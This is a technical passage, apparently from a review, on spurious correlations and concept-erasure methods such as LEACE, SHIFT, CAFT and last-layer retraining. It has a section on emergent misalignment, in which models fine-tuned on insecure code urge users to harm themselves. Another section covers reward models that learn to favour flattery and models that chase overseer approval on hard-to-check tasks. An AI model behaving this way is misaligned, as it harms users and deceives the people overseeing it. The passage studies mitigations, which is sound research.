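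How much this matters for robustness depends on which layers use the edited representation. If the edit comes just before a linear output layer, it only has to stop a linear classifier from using the concept. If it comes earlier, the later layers together can use the concept nonlinearly. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply LEACE at every layer. They fit it to the first layer's activations, pass the edited activations to the next layer, and fit it again there.

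Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from language models. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B, an openly available model, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24. They attribute the extra error to the older method damaging other useful information, so an experiment with that method alone would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

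They doubt that anyone can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) likewise calls the problem largely open.

Two papers from 2026 try to remove a concept so that even nonlinear predictors cannot recover it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) removes a concept gradually and tracks how much useful information is lost with it. The method loses less on representations from more capable models, which keep different concepts better separated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an encoder to produce a representation that is statistically independent of the concept, and a decoder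 to rebuild the original from that representation and the concept's value. The paper derives its guarantees against nonlinear predictors from these two requirements.

### Deleting coordinates from image representations

If each coordinate of a representation stood for a single concept, engineers could delete the background coordinates instead of using these projections. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023). They knew the background of every training image. Using outlines of the birds, they measured how strongly each coordinate depended on pixels inside and outside the outline, then trained a linear classifier on the coordinates that depended most on the bird.

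With a ResNet-50, keeping the best 100 of 2,048 coordinates raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. A linear classifier trained on balanced data from the same representation reached 82.9%, so the representation contained enough information to do much better. The individual coordinates had some meaning, because the benefit disappeared when Darbinyan and colleagues rotated the representation at random before selecting coordinates. But with DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels, selecting coordinates made the results worse, apparently because each coordinate mixes bird and background.

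Since a linear classifier can read both the bird and the background, Darbinyan and colleagues guessed that a linear transformation could separate them. They trained a linear autoencoder, which maps a representation z to a new vector and then reconstructs z from it. The new vector has three parts: z_y for the bird, z_c for the background and z_n for everything else. Training minimises

CE(ŷ, y) + CE(ĉ, c) + 10‖ẑ − z‖ + 50·HSIC(z_y, z_c).

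The two cross-entropy terms, CE, train z_y to predict the bird's label y and z_c to predict the background c. The third term is the reconstruction error. HSIC measures statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence, so the last term penalizes dependence between the bird and background parts. Darbinyan and colleagues first removed the correlation between label and cue by repeating images from the small groups. Makar and colleagues did the same by weighting their training examples.

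| Input to the linear classifier (ResNet-50) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| Best 100 coordinates | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder, z_y | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| 20 main directions of z_y | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| Full representation, trained on balanced data | 92.3% | 82.9% |

The autoencoder nearly closed the gap, but deliberate removal may not explain all of the improvement. A classifier trained on all three parts should have performed the same as one trained on the original representation, but its worst-group accuracy was about six points higher. Darbinyan and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder happened to lose some background information. The method also needs a background label for every training image. An engineer with those labels could instead retrain only the last layer on balanced groups.

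*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not need such labels. It assumes that a strong spurious cue places unusual examples closer to the average of the wrong class, so a waterbird on land might lie closer to the landbirds. The method splits each class into a common group and a rare one by checking which class average each example is closer to. It uses the midpoint between the two groups' averages to estimate what the class average would be if the cue were balanced, then moves the examples towards that estimate with a simple rescaling of the coordinates. Worst-group accuracy rose by about 20% on average compared with ordinary training, over four image and text tasks and a medical dataset. The split works only if the cue is strong enough. In the paper's model, a cue that agrees with the label 95% of the time must be at least 5% larger in scale than the core feature.

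### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

All of these methods need examples in which the cue and the label disagree, or at least a label for the cue. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for cues without either. They address the problem that a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x),

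where each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is its strength for this input, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part left unexplained. Training keeps ε(x) small while allowing only a few of the strengths to be above zero at once. There are many more directions than dimensions, so each can specialise, and people can often tell what a direction represents by reading the passages where it is strongest. Researchers call these directions, or their strengths, the autoencoder's features.

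Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use them in a method called SHIFT, which has four steps.

1. For each feature, estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if the feature's strength were zero. The product −fᵢ · ∂loss/∂fᵢ gives a quick approximation for all the features at once. The most influential ones make up the classifier's "circuit".
2. A person inspects each feature in the circuit and judges whether it is relevant to the task.
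3. Set the irrelevant features to zero, which researchers call ablating them.
4. If accuracy has suffered, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

To test this, they made an extreme version of Bias in Bios. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They built classifiers on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit to be irrelevant. Many were obviously about gender, such as features that promote words associated with women.

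| Method | Pythia: accuracy | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Ablating random features | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

SHIFT with retraining came close to training on balanced data, even though gender and profession were perfectly correlated in its training examples. Ablating individual neurons instead worked poorly. Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of them, and even when they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to ablate, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5% for Pythia and 5.6% for Gemma.

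#### Is Bias in Bios too easy?

Later experiments on the Pythia model suggest that the task hardly requires a sparse autoencoder. A classifier trained on the biased biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. It used an earlier layer than Marks and colleagues did. With their layer, accuracy was 86.5%, still far above ordinary training.

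Most of the benefit of SHIFT also came from features close to individual words. Ablating only the ten features just after the model's input layer, where each vector still represents a single word or word fragment, gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Ablating the other 45 gave 58.5%, and ablating all 55 gave 76.0%.

The critics who ran these experiments blame the dataset rather than SHIFT. Deleting words requires someone to know beforehand that gender is the problem and that a short list of words reveals most of the information about it. A person using SHIFT could in principle discover an unexpected cue by reading the features. But gender was an easy cue to anticipate, so Bias in Bios can't show whether SHIFT has this advantage. A better test would use a cue that no word list captures, such as whether an answer is deceptive.

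### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a finished classifier, and the edit has to stay in place whenever the classifier runs. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) introduces CAFT, which uses ablation to change what a language model learns during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower dataset.

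1. Fine-tune the model normally and look for directions in its activations that represent unwanted concepts. One way is to compute the change in activations caused by the fine-tuning and extract its main directions with principal component analysis (PCA). Another is to use a sparse autoencoder.
2. Have a person interpret the directions from examples. These come from the training data, or from the fine-tuned model's replies to generic prompts, so no examples of the new conditions are needed.
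3. Fine-tune the original model again while projecting the unwanted directions out of its activations. The projection also removes them from the gradients, so training cannot lower the loss through those directions.
4. Stop projecting once training ends. The finished model runs normally.

One test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write code with security holes may also encourage users to harm themselves when asked about something unrelated. Casademunt and colleagues found directions active on text about crime, violence or secrecy. Ablating the PCA directions made misaligned answers 18 times rarer in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 times rarer in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models could still write insecure code.

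CAFT seems to do more than make models learn less of everything, because models trained on fewer examples of insecure code were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code. Removing directions chosen by a person also worked better than removing random directions or the largest ones.

Two other tasks had a spurious cue in all the training examples. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar and ignore the usual gender of a profession. In the other, each prompt contained two multiple-choice questions, and the model had to learn which one to answer. Casademunt and colleagues then reversed the cue in the test data. In some settings, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. Sparse autoencoders worked better than PCA on these tasks. CAFT failed when one question was about subject–verb agreement and the other about pronouns, because the researchers found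 it hard to isolate directions for two such similar grammatical concepts.

CAFT also takes a lot of manual work, and the model may encode the unwanted concept outside the ablated directions. Even perfect ablation blocks only one solution, so the model could learn another unintended one. Casademunt and colleagues expect examples of good behaviour to work better than CAFT against emergent misalignment when they are available.

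#### Why CAFT works

CAFT may work because the model cannot use the ablated concept and has to learn the task some other way. "Persona Vectors" suggests another explanation. It got similar results by adding an unwanted direction during training, so that the model had no need to learn it. It also points out that setting a direction to zero is not neutral. If activations along a "misaligned" direction normally average −3, setting them to zero moves them three units towards misalignment. CAFT might therefore work in the same way, by adding the unwanted direction.

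In reply, the CAFT researchers tested the projection's two effects separately. When they changed the activations but let gradients flow normally, one model improved almost as much as with full CAFT, while a second did not improve at all. When they blocked only the gradients, the second model got most of the benefit of full CAFT. Blocking a concept therefore seems to explain the result in the second model, but the change in activations may explain most of the improvement in the first. The researchers do not know why the models differ.

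#### Follow-ups in 2026

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) calculates the relevant direction from the change in the model's weights during fine-tuning, without a human search or labels for the cue. The method then edits the weight gradients so that training does not learn the spurious correlation. It leaves the concept itself in the representation, so the model can continue any valid use it made of the concept before fine-tuning.

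*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tests whether the choice of concept matters. During fine-tuning, blocking sparse-autoencoder features related to artefacts in the data improved ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made it worse. This counts against the idea that blocking any features helps by making the model simpler.

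### Reward models and unintended rules

Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT partly with AI alignment in mind, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. A language model trained on human feedback could learn to behave well or to do whatever wins its overseer's approval. As long as people can judge every answer correctly, both rules earn the same reward. The rules can lead to different answers on tasks that are too hard for people to check, where a wrong answer may look right. If no training example distinguishes the two rules, giving some examples more weight cannot favour the intended one.

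The same problem affects reward models, which are networks that learn from human ratings to score a language model's answers during its training. If raters tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length and flattery, and the language model then learns to produce such answers.

Length is the easier cue to remove, because a program can measure it. LEACE also works for numerical concepts if the predictor minimises squared error, so an engineer could apply it before a reward model's final layer to produce a linear score with no correlation to length. But long answers may be better on average, because they cover more. The score would then have to be lower for a long answer than for a short one of the same quality, just as water lowered the bird score after erasure. Removing the correlation only among answers of equal quality would avoid this,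 but it requires a measure of quality that isn't affected by the raters' preference for length.

Flattery has no such simple measure, so the proposal is to apply SHIFT by finding the features that most influence the reward and ablating or weakening those that respond to flattery. The tests of SHIFT and CAFT described above are weak evidence that this would work, because they used biographies, insecure code and multiple-choice questions. It is fairly easy to tell a feature for gender from one for nursing, but a feature that responds when an answer agrees with the user is harder to judge, because the user is sometimes right.

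## The opposing case: keep the cues and change how they are used

A network that misclassifies a gull in a forest as a landbird may still represent the gull's bill accurately but give it too little weight. Opponents of removal think this is common. They would keep the background in the network and either change the weights or add features so that no single one determines the answer.

### Spreading the weight over many features

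Globerson and Roweis (2006) proposed an early version of this idea in *Nightmare at Test Time*. They studied linear classifiers that lose some features after training, as when camera pixels die or spammers stop using a word such as "hurricane". Because nobody can know in advance which features will be lost, they trained the classifiers for the worst case.

A linear classifier with weights w is right about an example when its margin, y·(w·x), is positive. The margin is a sum of one contribution per feature, y·wⱼ·xⱼ. Globerson and Roweis imagine an adversary who may set any K features of each example to zero. The most harmful choice is to delete the K largest contributions, whose sum they call sᵢ for example i. Training then minimises

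½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + sᵢ]₊,

where [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero and C sets the balance between small weights and small errors. This is a min-max problem, because sᵢ is itself the result of a maximisation. They rewrite it as a quadratic program, which standard software can solve for about a thousand examples with a thousand features.

Suppose a waterbird photograph has three features, for the bill, the feet and the water, each equal to 1. The weights (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1) both give a margin of 3. By deleting one feature, the adversary can reduce the margin to 0 with the first set of weights, but only to 2 with the second. If the water feature instead reverses to −1, the margin is −3 with the first set and 1 with the second, so spreading the weight helps in that case too.

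This advice is the opposite of removing features. Deleting the water feature makes the classifier depend entirely on the other two, so losing either one matters more. Globerson and Roweis keep all three and train the classifier to work when any one of them is missing. They also don't need to know which cue is unstable, only roughly how many may fail at once.

They compared their method with a support vector machine, which uses the same loss without the adversary. On handwritten digits, their classifier's error rose more slowly as they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels. On a public set of emails, their classifier did better even with no words deleted. On emails from one author's own mailbox, its advantage disappeared after they deleted about 20 of the 185 words. They chose K using data with the same number of deletions as the test data, which an engineer facing an unknown shift could not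 do. The method also protects poorly against a change that affects many features together, such as replacing the lake behind a bird, which covers thousands of pixels.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Redundant features can hurt robustness to distribution shift*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They filtered the high frequencies out of CIFAR-10 images. Networks trained on the original images did badly on the filtered ones, but networks trained on the filtered images were equally accurate on both. To explain this, the researchers measured the smallest change in each frequency band that altered a network's answer. For networks trained on filtered images, the high-frequency change had to be much larger. They concluded that networks become sensitive to any feature that predicts the label, even one they don't need, and recommended erasing redundant features from the training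 data.

The two results are compatible, because ordinary training never requires a network to work without a feature. Jo and Bengio's experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests what happens when training does require it. A network trained on low-pass, randomly filtered and unfiltered images together did almost as well on low-pass test images as one trained on low-pass images alone, and its error on normal images was about one percentage point lower. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues accept that training with high-frequency noise would probably work as well as erasure, but they expect it to take much longer.

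### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier that weights the features computed by the earlier layers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces deep feature reweighting, which retrains only this layer.

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the ordinary, biased data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
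3. Take a small dataset in which every group is equally common, so that the background does not predict the bird.
4. Train a new last layer on it by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

They repeated the last step on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on four datasets. Group DRO needs group labels for all the training data, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the validation set.

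| Dataset and spurious cue | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments: groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

A new last layer can use only what the earlier layers compute, so the network must have learned the core features during ordinary training. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the backgrounds of test images with plain grey. The Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% without any retraining. For a network trained with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Training on birds without backgrounds gave 95.5%, so the backgrounds had hardly interfered with learning the birds' features.

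These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the core features before they were trained on Waterbirds. To test networks without this advantage, Kirichenko and colleagues made images that stacked two pictures. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious cue, and the bottom half showed the object to classify. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify the object almost perfectly. When the digit always matched, a new last layer still worked if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. A simple cue that always matches the label can therefore stop a network from learning a harder one properly.

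Texture was also harder to correct than background. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on Stylized-ImageNet raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas Geirhos and colleagues reached 81% by training the whole network on those images. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, retraining the last layer can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

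Retraining is closer to removal than its supporters suggest. If the new layer gives a background feature zero weight, the output no longer depends on that feature, much as with concept erasure. But the feature stays in the representation, so an engineer can restore its weight for a camera where it helps. Retraining also needs images that break the correlation, and it did very badly when Roder and Schweighofer left them out.

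### Adjusting the features to each environment

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar diagnosis with datasets whose environments differ in style, such as photographs and sketches. They trained a network on some environments, froze its features, and fitted a new last layer on labelled examples from both those environments and the test environment, whose labels would normally be unavailable. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points above the best methods of the time, and usually close to that of a whole network trained with the same access to test labels.

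The same cheat worked much less well on features from the original pretrained network, before any training on the task. This suggests that the result was not simply due to a last layer with enough inputs being able to fit almost anything. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that ordinary training had produced good enough features and that the main problem was finding a robust classifier to put on top of them.

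Their own method, domain-adjusted regression (DARE), tries to do this without cheating. Suppose one hospital's scanner gives a feature a standard deviation of 2 and another's gives it 5. Readings of 4 and 10 above the local average are both two standard deviations high, and they may mean the same thing. A method that demands one fixed rule for the raw readings might discard the feature, while DARE rescales it. It minimises

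Σ_e E_e[ℓ(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)x, y)], subject to softmax(βᵀΣ_e^(−1/2)μ_e) = (1/k)·**1** for every environment e.

Here x is the frozen feature vector, μ_e and Σ_e are its mean and covariance in environment e, β holds the classifier's weights, and k is the number of classes. Multiplying by Σ_e^(−1/2) gives the features the same spread in every environment. The constraint makes the classifier assign equal probability to every class for an average input, so a shift in the averages should not affect the predictions. For a new environment, DARE uses the average of the training environments' adjustments, or the new environment's own covariance if unlabelled data from it are available.

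Rosenfeld and colleagues regard invariant risk minimization as too conservative, because it discards features that vary even if future variation is likely to be mild. They prove that DARE has the lowest worst-case error when new kinds of variation are limited. In their model, however, DARE still ignores every direction in which the environments' averages differ, because it cannot align them.

On Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in four styles, DARE beat ordinary training by about three points in each style. On one part of another dataset it was about four points worse. DARE's gains are much smaller than those from cheating with labels from the new environment, so without those labels it missed most of the benefit of good features. DARE also assumes that the adjusted features have the same relation to the label everywhere. The colours in Colored MNIST violate this assumption,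 because their link to the label reverses while their average and spread stay the same.

### When ordinary training learns too few features

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked when ordinary training (ERM) learns features well enough. They analysed a small convolutional network on data with one core and one spurious feature, each of which agrees with the label with some probability. For a simplified version of the network, they prove that ERM learns both features, and that the spurious one grows faster than the core one at every step if it agrees with the label more often. So the core feature may be weak when training stops.

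Removal methods also depend on which features the network has already learned. Chen and colleagues show that a strong IRM penalty, applied from the start, keeps the network from learning either the core feature or the spurious one. Applied after enough ordinary training, the penalty strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. But if the network has barely learned the core feature by then, the penalty weakens that too. In this model, IRM selects among features the network already has and doesn't create new ones.

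#### Rich feature construction

One response is to make the network learn more features before anyone chooses among them. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) proposed a four-step algorithm for this, nicknamed Bonsai, in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*. Two of the three had also co-written the paper that introduced IRM.

1. Train a network normally and split the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
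2. Train a new network to minimise the larger of the two groups' average losses. If the first network relied on colour, colour misleads in the second group, so the new network has to find another cue.
3. Split the examples again by the new network's answers, add these groups to the earlier ones, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
4. Train a single network whose representation allows a separate linear layer to reproduce the answers of each earlier network.

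On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 54.0% from a random start, 68.9% after ordinary training for a carefully chosen time, and 69.9% on frozen Bonsai features. The features alone were not enough, because an ordinary last layer trained on them still relied on colour, the better predictor in the training data, and scored only 35.6%.

Bonsai helped more on Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy and varied widely between runs. Training only a last layer in the ordinary way on frozen Bonsai features averaged 78.2%, with much less variation. A third round of discovery lowered this to 72.9%, apparently because the extra features were poor and took up space in the representation.

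Zhang and colleagues took Camelyon17 as evidence against Rosenfeld and colleagues, because methods such as IRM reached only about 70% on frozen features from ordinary training. But Chen and colleagues later reached 95.1% by fitting a last layer to such features using labelled images, including some from the new hospital. Ordinary training had therefore learned the necessary features, but the other methods lacked a way to weight them without labels from that hospital.

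Chen and colleagues' method, feature augmented training (FeAT), resembles Bonsai but makes one network keep its old features while it learns new ones. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.6% with FeAT's features, up from 59.8% with frozen features from ordinary training. On Camelyon17, Group DRO improved from 76.1% to 80.4%. However, when Chen and colleagues fitted the last layer with suitable labelled data, FeAT's features beat ordinary ones by less than two points on four realistic datasets and matched them on a fifth. Richer features seem to help mainly by making the right ones easier to select.

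#### Several predictors on different cues

Other methods train several predictors and try to make them rely on different cues. Zhang and colleagues describe one, by Teney and colleagues, that trains many classifiers on the same representation and penalises them for responding to the input in similar ways. The method works best if the representation already contains varied features, and someone still has to choose among the classifiers.

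Some methods choose by a rule, keeping the cue that is second easiest to learn. One such method scored 70.9% on Colored MNIST in tests by Zhang and colleagues. When they changed the noise so that shape predicted the label better than colour, its score fell to 51.0%, while an ordinary last layer on Bonsai features reached 71.7%. The rule had worked on the original dataset because its designers made colour, the easiest cue, the wrong one to use.

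### Relearning the cue in the new environment

The most direct alternative to removal is to learn what the unstable cue predicts in the new environment and use it accordingly. In the Colored MNIST test set, a classifier that reverses the original colour rule is right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone. The difficulty is detecting the reversal without labels for the new images.

In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduce stable feature boosting, a method that uses the stable cue to supply the missing labels.

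1. On the training environments, learn a stable predictor, for example with IRM, and a separate set of unstable features.
2. In the new environment, let the stable predictor label the unlabelled images. Some of these "pseudo-labels" will be wrong.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct its probabilities for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
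5. Combine the corrected predictions with the stable ones.

The third step has to exclude the stable features, because a classifier that could use them would reproduce the pseudo-labels perfectly and learn nothing about colour.

#### The correction

Let Ŷ be the pseudo-label and Y the true label, each 0 or 1. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the fractions of true 0s and true 1s that the pseudo-labels get right. Write X_S for the stable features and X_U for the unstable ones. If the errors in the pseudo-labels are unrelated to X_U within each class, then

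Pr[Ŷ = 1 | X_U] = (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)·Pr[Y = 1 | X_U] + 1 − ε₀.

Solving for the quantity of interest gives

Pr[Y = 1 | X_U] = (Pr[Ŷ = 1 | X_U] + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Suppose red indicated class 1 in training, but only 10% of red digits in the new environment belong to class 1. Pseudo-labels based on shape are right 75% of the time in both classes. The share of red digits with pseudo-label 1 is then 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 30%. The correction gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true figure. Given enough images, pseudo-labels that are wrong a quarter of the time can therefore be used to recover exactly how colour relates to the label in the new environment. The method also needs no new labels to estimate the accuracies ε₀ and ε₁, because it uses the stable predictor's probabilities.

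The last step adds the two predictions as log-odds and subtracts the log-odds of the class itself, so as not to count the class's overall frequency twice:

logit Pr[Y | X_S, X_U] = logit Pr[Y | X_S] + logit Pr[Y | X_U] − logit Pr[Y].

If the classes are equally common, a red digit whose shape suggests class 1 has log-odds of 1.10 − 2.20 − 0 = −1.10 for class 1, or a 25% chance. Colour outweighs shape, and red now indicates the opposite class from the one it indicated in training.

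#### The conditions

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible classifier as the unlabelled data grow, under three main conditions.

- **Stability.** The relation between the stable features and the label is the same in the new environment.
- **Informativeness.** The stable features predict the label there at least slightly better than chance. Weaker features only mean that the method needs more unlabelled data.
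- **Conditional independence.** Among examples with the same label in the same environment, the stable and unstable features are unrelated.

The stable predictor's probabilities must also be accurate, and the new classifier must learn to predict the pseudo-labels well.

Eastwood and colleagues show with a small example why independence matters. Let X_S and X_U be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The labels Y₁ = X_S·X_U and Y₂ = X_S·(1 − X_U) have the same relation to X_S but opposite relations to X_U. The unlabelled data and the stable predictor are the same for both labels, so they cannot be used to tell the labels apart. In photographs, the condition could fail if birds on water are usually farther from the camera. Their bills would be harder to see, so the pseudo-labels would contain more errors on water backgrounds and the correction would be wrong.

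#### The gains

On Colored MNIST, the stable predictor scored 70.6% and the full method 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a network trained on labelled images from the test environment. Using the pseudo-labels without correction gave 78.0%. Correcting for their errors and adjusting the stable predictor's probabilities raised this to 84.9%, and repeating the procedure with the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels raised it to 88.1%.

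On PACS, adaptation raised accuracy by two to three points in each of the four styles, although there was no reason to think that independence held. On synthetic data built to violate independence, it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may have been mild or that a weaker condition might be enough. On Camelyon17, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

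Stable feature boosting still has the main difficulty of removal, because it must begin with a predictor that ignores the unstable cue. If IRM fails to find one, the pseudo-labels in the new environment will depend on the wrong cue. But when the method works, it recovers accuracy that a purely invariant predictor loses. It could also use a feature that was missing from the training data. Eastwood and colleagues give the example of a diabetes predictor based on age and genetics that learns to use glucose levels from unlabelled records.

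### Broad pretraining as a substitute

Large models train on such varied data that many accidental correlations should be weaker than in a single small dataset. If the models also learn many features, engineers might not need to remove any. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives this idea limited support.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models from mid-2025 or earlier on 124 spurious patterns found in realistic questions about images. Even the best of these models often relied on the misleading cue. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples that broke some of the patterns also helped with patterns not covered in that training, but it lowered overall performance. Qwen3-VL's weak worst-group score on Waterbirds also suggests that breadth alone does not solve the problem.

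Fine-tuning can also introduce correlations that pretraining did not contain. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on synthetic tasks where a spurious cue was present at a rate of 10% or 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher rate. Two preference-based methods, which learn from judgements of answer quality, held up relatively well on mathematical reasoning, but no method was best on every task.

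A more targeted approach builds robustness into an image model before it learns any particular task. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a frozen pretrained model converts pictures of objects without backgrounds into vectors. A second model then learns to produce each object's vector from pictures of that object on many random backgrounds. This should protect later classifiers even when the background always predicts the label in their training data. The method still removes a feature, but at an earlier stage, because its designers decided beforehand that the background should not matter.

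Training settings can reduce a network's reliance on spurious cues without anyone having to identify those cues first. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that taking larger steps during training makes networks less dependent on spurious features and easier to compress.

### Can a cue that stays available return?

Supporters of removal can reply that a cue left in the data or the network may regain its influence with further training. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST without the colours, so that it relied on shape, and then continued training it on the coloured images. For this second stage they used six methods designed to reject colour, including IRM and V-REx, each at the strongest penalty they had considered. The network still began to rely more on colour, and its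 test accuracy fell.

Adding features carries a similar risk. FeAT reached 70.6% on the Colored MNIST test after two rounds, but a third round destroyed features it had learned, and accuracy fell to 10.1%. Chen and colleagues therefore stop adding rounds when the network starts to fail on examples it previously classified correctly. Freezing the representation also helps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, five of the six methods mostly kept their accuracy when the Bonsai features were frozen, even though the last layer could still change.

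Zhang and colleagues' network had received no colour images before the further training began, so the drift also shows that removing a cue from the training data gives no lasting protection if later data contain it. Keeping a greyscale conversion or low-pass filter in front of the network does give lasting protection, because the cue never reaches the network.

Cues can also become unreliable because people manipulate them. A spammer who learns which words a filter treats as signs of legitimate email can add them to every message. Spreading the filter's weight over many words limits the damage from a few such additions, but not from a complete rewrite. If the filter relearns what words indicate from recent emails, the spammer can change the words again.

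Some recent work on language models takes a middle position by leaving a concept in the model but preventing fine-tuning from creating new reliance on it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* does this by editing gradients. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code, the edits eliminated misaligned answers to general questions and kept 98% of the performance gained on the coding task.

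In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) instead edit the model after fine-tuning. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, use singular value decomposition to write the difference as a sum of simple components ordered by size, and keep only the largest. On CivilComments, this reduced the accuracy gap associated with the spurious cue by a factor of up to five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Keeping the smallest components, keeping a random selection, or restricting fine-tuning to equally few components from the start did not have the same effect. Sun and Troitskii infer that the model's response to the shortcut lies mostly in the small components, but they call the evidence preliminary. Both methods correct a single round of fine-tuning, so a later round on biased data could make the model rely on the cue again.

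## Are fine detail and texture the cause of the failures?

A cue causes failures after a distribution shift only if the network relies on it and the shift changes its relation to the label. Both conditions are well established for the backgrounds in Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, most of the errors on the worst group disappeared. The evidence for texture and fine detail is much weaker, although the claim that image networks are biased towards texture is widely known.

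### The cue-conflict test

The claim rests largely on an experiment that Geirhos and colleagues published alongside Stylized-ImageNet. They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side, from 16 everyday categories. They used only pictures that four ImageNet networks all classified correctly. They then used style transfer to make 1,280 images combining the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

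People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks classified the same images. The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

where n_shape and n_texture count the answers that match the shape's category and the texture's category. Answers that match neither do not count.

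People chose the shape in 95.9% of the decisions that counted, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for three older networks. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-trained networks mainly recognise textures. Training on stylized images both raised the shape bias and made networks more robust to most distortions, so the texture bias looked like a cause of the failures.

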